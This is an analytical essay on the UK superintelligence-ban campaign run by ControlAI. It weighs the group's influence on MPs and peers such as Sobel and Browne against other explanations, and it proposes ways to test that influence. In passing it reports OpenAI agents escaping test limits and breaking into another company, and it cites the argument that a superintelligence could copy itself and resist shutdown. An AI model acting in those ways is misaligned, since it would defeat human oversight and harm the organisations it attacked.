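Sobel went further than ControlAI's statement. In LabourList on 15 December 2025, he argued for "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal", with the AI Security Institute as the likely regulator. He also cited more than 100 parliamentarians who, like him, supported the statement. He had recently signed an international open letter calling for a prohibition.

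The article was friendly to the government. Sobel blamed "competing priorities" for the missing AI bill and wanted ministers to put the ban in that bill. The King's Speech of May 2026 made that outcome much less likely. A month later, MPs debated his kill switch amendment but did not vote on it.

By July he was no longer waiting for ministers. He announced in PoliticsHome that he would introduce his own bill in September, and urged peers to take up the kill switch in the autumn. His two new reasons for acting were that OpenAI's systems had broken into another company and that Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, had said the best plan was not to build superintelligence yet.

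Sobel's position on a ban hardly changed between December and September, but he went from asking the government to legislate to putting a bill before Parliament himself. The government's inaction explains the switch at least as well as ControlAI's persuasion does, because he already wanted a ban when he was still hoping ministers would introduce one.

ControlAI made the change easier. By May it had a draft bill and was inviting members to introduce it. An MP's office could hardly have written a 42-clause text on its own, though Sobel didn't need one to make his ten-minute speech.

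### Lord Browne

Browne instead argued for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, written as he retired from the Lords in 2026. He wanted Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

Browne drew on his experience as defence secretary and his later work on nuclear disarmament. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argued that nobody can give a similar reassurance about AI, because today's leading AI scientists warn that they have no method of controlling a machine more intelligent than people.

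The comparison shows clearly what evidence is missing, but the physicists were answering a much narrower question. They could use known laws of physics to estimate whether a chain reaction would spread. Nobody has an equivalent theory for a system that doesn't exist, so we can't judge how large the danger is from the lack of a reassuring calculation.

Browne's other argument was that a nuclear weapon is a tool, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. Building one, he argued, would mean giving a weapon control over itself. Whether or not he was right, this explains why someone who spent years trying to limit a technology that states can control would want to ban one they might not be able to control.

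Like Sobel, Browne had signed an international call for a prohibition in 2025, so the campaign statement asked both men for less than they already supported. Browne was retiring from the Lords by the time he wrote his article, and was therefore giving up the powers that would have helped the campaign most, which were to introduce bills, propose amendments and vote. His endorsement is still useful to the campaign because he is a former defence secretary.

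### What ControlAI did directly

Parliament's records contain good evidence of ControlAI's help. Lord Fairfax said he had received its support "in preparing this speech", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), and Baroness Ritchie said she understood from its policy advisers that no technical solution was in sight. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked the group for its support, and Lord Clement-Jones described its proposals in detail. All five peers are on the list of signatories.

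Lord Stevenson, who opposed suppressing superintelligence, said in Hunt's debate that he had written his speech himself and had "not consulted any other agency, alive or automatic" (Parallel Parliament).

Supporters also use some of the same phrases. ControlAI says the kill switch amendment defines superintelligence partly by its power to "upend international stability". Foster had spoken of "upending international stability" in January, and Browne used the phrase in his article. Browne and Sobel both called superintelligence a "threat actor". Lord Goldsmith warned on 8 January about being left "scrambling for retroactive solutions", and Foster warned on 29 January about "scrambling with retroactive fixes".

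Foster was at the earlier debate, so she could have picked up the last phrase from Goldsmith. But together, the similarities suggest that several members were using ControlAI's notes. This is ordinary lobbying, but it means that five speeches making the same argument may be weaker evidence of independent concern than they seem.

ControlAI also drew up the ban bill, as Pinsent Masons reported. Without ControlAI, Sobel would probably still have argued for a ban, but MPs and journalists would have had no detailed proposal to examine.

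### What ControlAI claims

On the page about its British work, ControlAI says it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office since November 2024. It also says it advises on legislation, amendments and debates, and gives the kill switch as an example. It measures its success by the people it has reached, the support it has won and its press coverage. It does not claim on the page that it has changed government policy.

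The page doesn't say whether ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office under Starmer or Burnham, or whom it met. ControlAI had presented a draft bill there by May 2026, while Starmer was still in office. His last King's Speech contained no AI bill, and there is no sign that ControlAI persuaded his government.

In his report on 2025, Andrea Miotti also measures progress largely by the number of supporters. His group has called them the world's first coalition of their kind. Miotti told the Epoch Times, in remarks carried by California Insider, that most lawmakers still hadn't heard of superintelligence.

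If Miotti was right about how little lawmakers knew, the briefings probably taught members something. Someone who has never heard of superintelligence can't ask a minister about it. But Miotti has an interest in the claim, and the members who did the most were hardly typical.

### Members who were already concerned

Fairfax told peers that he had first spoken about the dangers of AI in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*. UK Parliament lists him among the 21 speakers for the second reading of Holmes's first AI bill, along with Clement-Jones and Camrose, who was then the minister for AI. Hansard dates that debate to 22 March 2024, about eight months before ControlAI began its briefings.

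By January 2026, Clement-Jones had co-chaired a cross-party parliamentary group on AI for nine years. He introduced a bill on public bodies' use of AI on 9 September 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *New private members bill on AI in the public sector*.

At least three of the 11 signatories who spoke in January were therefore working on AI before the campaign reached them. They would probably have spoken about AI anyway, so crediting ControlAI with all their later work would be a mistake.

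However, signatories who were already interested in AI were not necessarily interested in superintelligence. Clement-Jones's 2024 bill dealt with automated decisions by public bodies. By 2026 he supported prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely. ControlAI may have influenced that change, but he had also joined a separate international initiative calling for limits on AI.

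Previous interest also does little to explain why less specialised members spoke. Baroness Browning told peers she was no expert and was worried about future generations. Ritchie credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding of the technical problem. A campaign is most likely to have prompted members like these to speak.

### The promise, recent events and expert warnings

Labour promised binding regulation before the campaign began, which explains why calls for a bill came from well beyond ControlAI's supporters. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative who is not on the list, complained in Fairfax's debate that the government had stalled on its promise. He was more worried about uncertainty for business than about extinction. The promise cannot explain why members began asking about superintelligence by name, because the manifesto didn't mention it.

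Advances in AI and warnings from experts explain that better. In Hunt's debate, five of the ten speakers other than the minister cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hunt also quoted AISI's warning of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". A minister can't easily dismiss the government's own specialists or the people building the technology.

But ControlAI's method was to bring these warnings to members' attention, so the warnings and the campaign aren't simply competing explanations. Both could have been necessary, because its briefings would have been much less convincing without Nobel Prize winners and company heads to quote, and many members might never have read their warnings without a briefing.

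Recent incidents influenced Parliament more independently of the campaign. On 4 September 2026 the Commons science committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and first raised the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The incident was serious enough for the committee to ask about it regardless of what campaigners were doing.

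Events alone don't always get attention, though. Baroness Berger told Ahmed she couldn't believe how far she had to scroll through the news to find a report of the OpenAI attack. Campaigners can keep politicians' attention on an incident after news coverage fades, as Sobel did by using the attack to announce his bill.

The July incident also doesn't seem to have increased the number of signatures, since the total barely changed between May and August. ControlAI may, however, have stopped recruiting for the statement and been concentrating on the bill. But the incident came before the September letter, and it may have made existing supporters more willing to back a ban.

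### Which explanation fits each outcome

| Outcome | Best explanation | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's 2024 promise | Labour's own policy | None as far as ControlAI is concerned, since the promise came first |
| Lords debates of January 2026 | ControlAI's help, given to peers some of whom were already concerned | Fairfax might have held a debate anyway |
| Kill switch amendment | ControlAI and Sobel working together | Sobel might have proposed something similar alone |
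| Bill to ban superintelligence | ControlAI for the text, Sobel for the decision to introduce it | Recent incidents may have affected the timing |
| Human rights committee's proposed ban | Concern about rights, with campaign supporters among the members | Nobody has published the private discussions |
| Business committee's ten gaps | Recent incidents and evidence from AI companies and AISI | ControlAI may have made the subject familiar |
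| Government's cyber amendment of October | Attacks and other incidents involving AI | The kill switch debates came first |
| Burnham's call for human control | AISI's letter and talks with company heads | Supporters had been asking for an international agreement |

ControlAI's influence is clearest where a single member could act without the government's agreement. It could help Fairfax with a speech or write a bill for Sobel, and in both cases the result was almost guaranteed. Ministers had to agree to any change in government policy, and the evidence that ControlAI influenced them is much weaker.

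The cyber amendment is the hardest case to judge. Ministers proposed their own clause only after both Houses had discussed the kill switch, so they may have adopted a milder version of a backbencher's idea, as governments often do.

But the timing also fits a government responding to the July incident and a growing number of cyber-attacks. The clause appears to be about investigating AI suppliers, whereas Sobel's would have let ministers shut systems down. If ministers had copied his idea, the two would probably be more alike. The campaign may have helped by showing that MPs and peers would accept AI clauses in the bill, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

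The reasons Burnham gave MPs in November, chiefly AISI's letter and his talks with AI companies, are enough to explain his change of tone, though politicians don't always give their real reasons. ControlAI's supporters had asked for an international agreement two months earlier, but their request at most made the proposal easier to announce.

The campaign probably led Parliament to discuss superintelligence earlier and more often than it otherwise would have, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the government became more worried.

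### A comparison that would say more

Researchers could use ControlAI's records to test some of this, because about half of the people it briefed did not sign. They could pair each signatory with someone who attended a briefing but declined to sign, matching them by party, House, previous speeches on AI and whether they had been ministers. They could then count how often each raised superintelligence over the following year.

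If signatories and the members who declined to sign were about equally active, signing probably added little to the effect of the briefing. If signatories were much more active, signing might have created a sense of commitment. But the members who declined might have been less convinced, and matching the groups by party and experience wouldn't remove that difference.

Testing the effect of the briefings themselves would require comparing members who had attended one with members who had not yet done so. Suppose ControlAI chose 200 similar peers who were willing to meet, then briefed a random 100 in the spring and the other 100 in the autumn. If 12 of the first group and three of the second raised superintelligence during the summer, the briefings would probably account for about nine of the 12. The estimate might be slightly too low, because a briefed peer who opens a debate can draw in unbriefed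 colleagues.

It is too late to run that experiment on the first 150 people, but with the dates of their briefings, researchers could compare members whom ControlAI reached late with those it reached early. This would be less reliable than a random order, because the group may have approached the most sympathetic people first. A list of briefing and signing dates would also show whether the peers who spoke in January had signed beforehand.

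Another useful comparison would be with similar parliaments where nobody ran a campaign. News of the OpenAI incident and the warnings from company heads reached politicians around the world. If members of those parliaments began asking about superintelligence just as often, ControlAI's part in Britain was probably small. Germany and Canada would be poor choices because ControlAI is active in both.

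### Whether the statement asked for too little

A broad statement attracts more signatories but puts less pressure on ministers. Camrose and Fairfax could both sign ControlAI's text, although one wanted countries to agree on a definition and the other wanted an international prohibition. Ministers could answer both by saying they took the risks seriously.

A long list of names can also make signatories seem to agree more than they do. In the January debate, Goldsmith said that many of those in the room had already called for a prohibition. Of the 12 speakers other than the minister, only he and Fairfax asked for one that day. He may have been thinking of the international letter, which several parliamentarians had signed, but a listener who knew only of ControlAI's list could have concluded that its supporters wanted a ban.

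ControlAI could reply that few politicians would have signed a call for a ban in 2024, when even the weaker text seemed too strong. A modest first request gave it a reason to meet members and a list of people to contact when it had a stronger request.

Most of the MPs behind the kill switch were on the list, which supports the practical part of this reply. There is much less evidence that signing changed what members would support. Sobel and Browne, the two best-documented cases, had both endorsed a prohibition by the end of 2025, and neither needed the statement to prepare him to do so.

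The statement's main drawback was probably delay, because through most of 2025 there was no specific law for its supporters to defend or ministers to reject. ControlAI could have asked new supporters to sign the statement and existing signatories to back a draft bill that year. Fewer would have agreed, but ministers would have had to explain before September 2026 why they objected to a ban.
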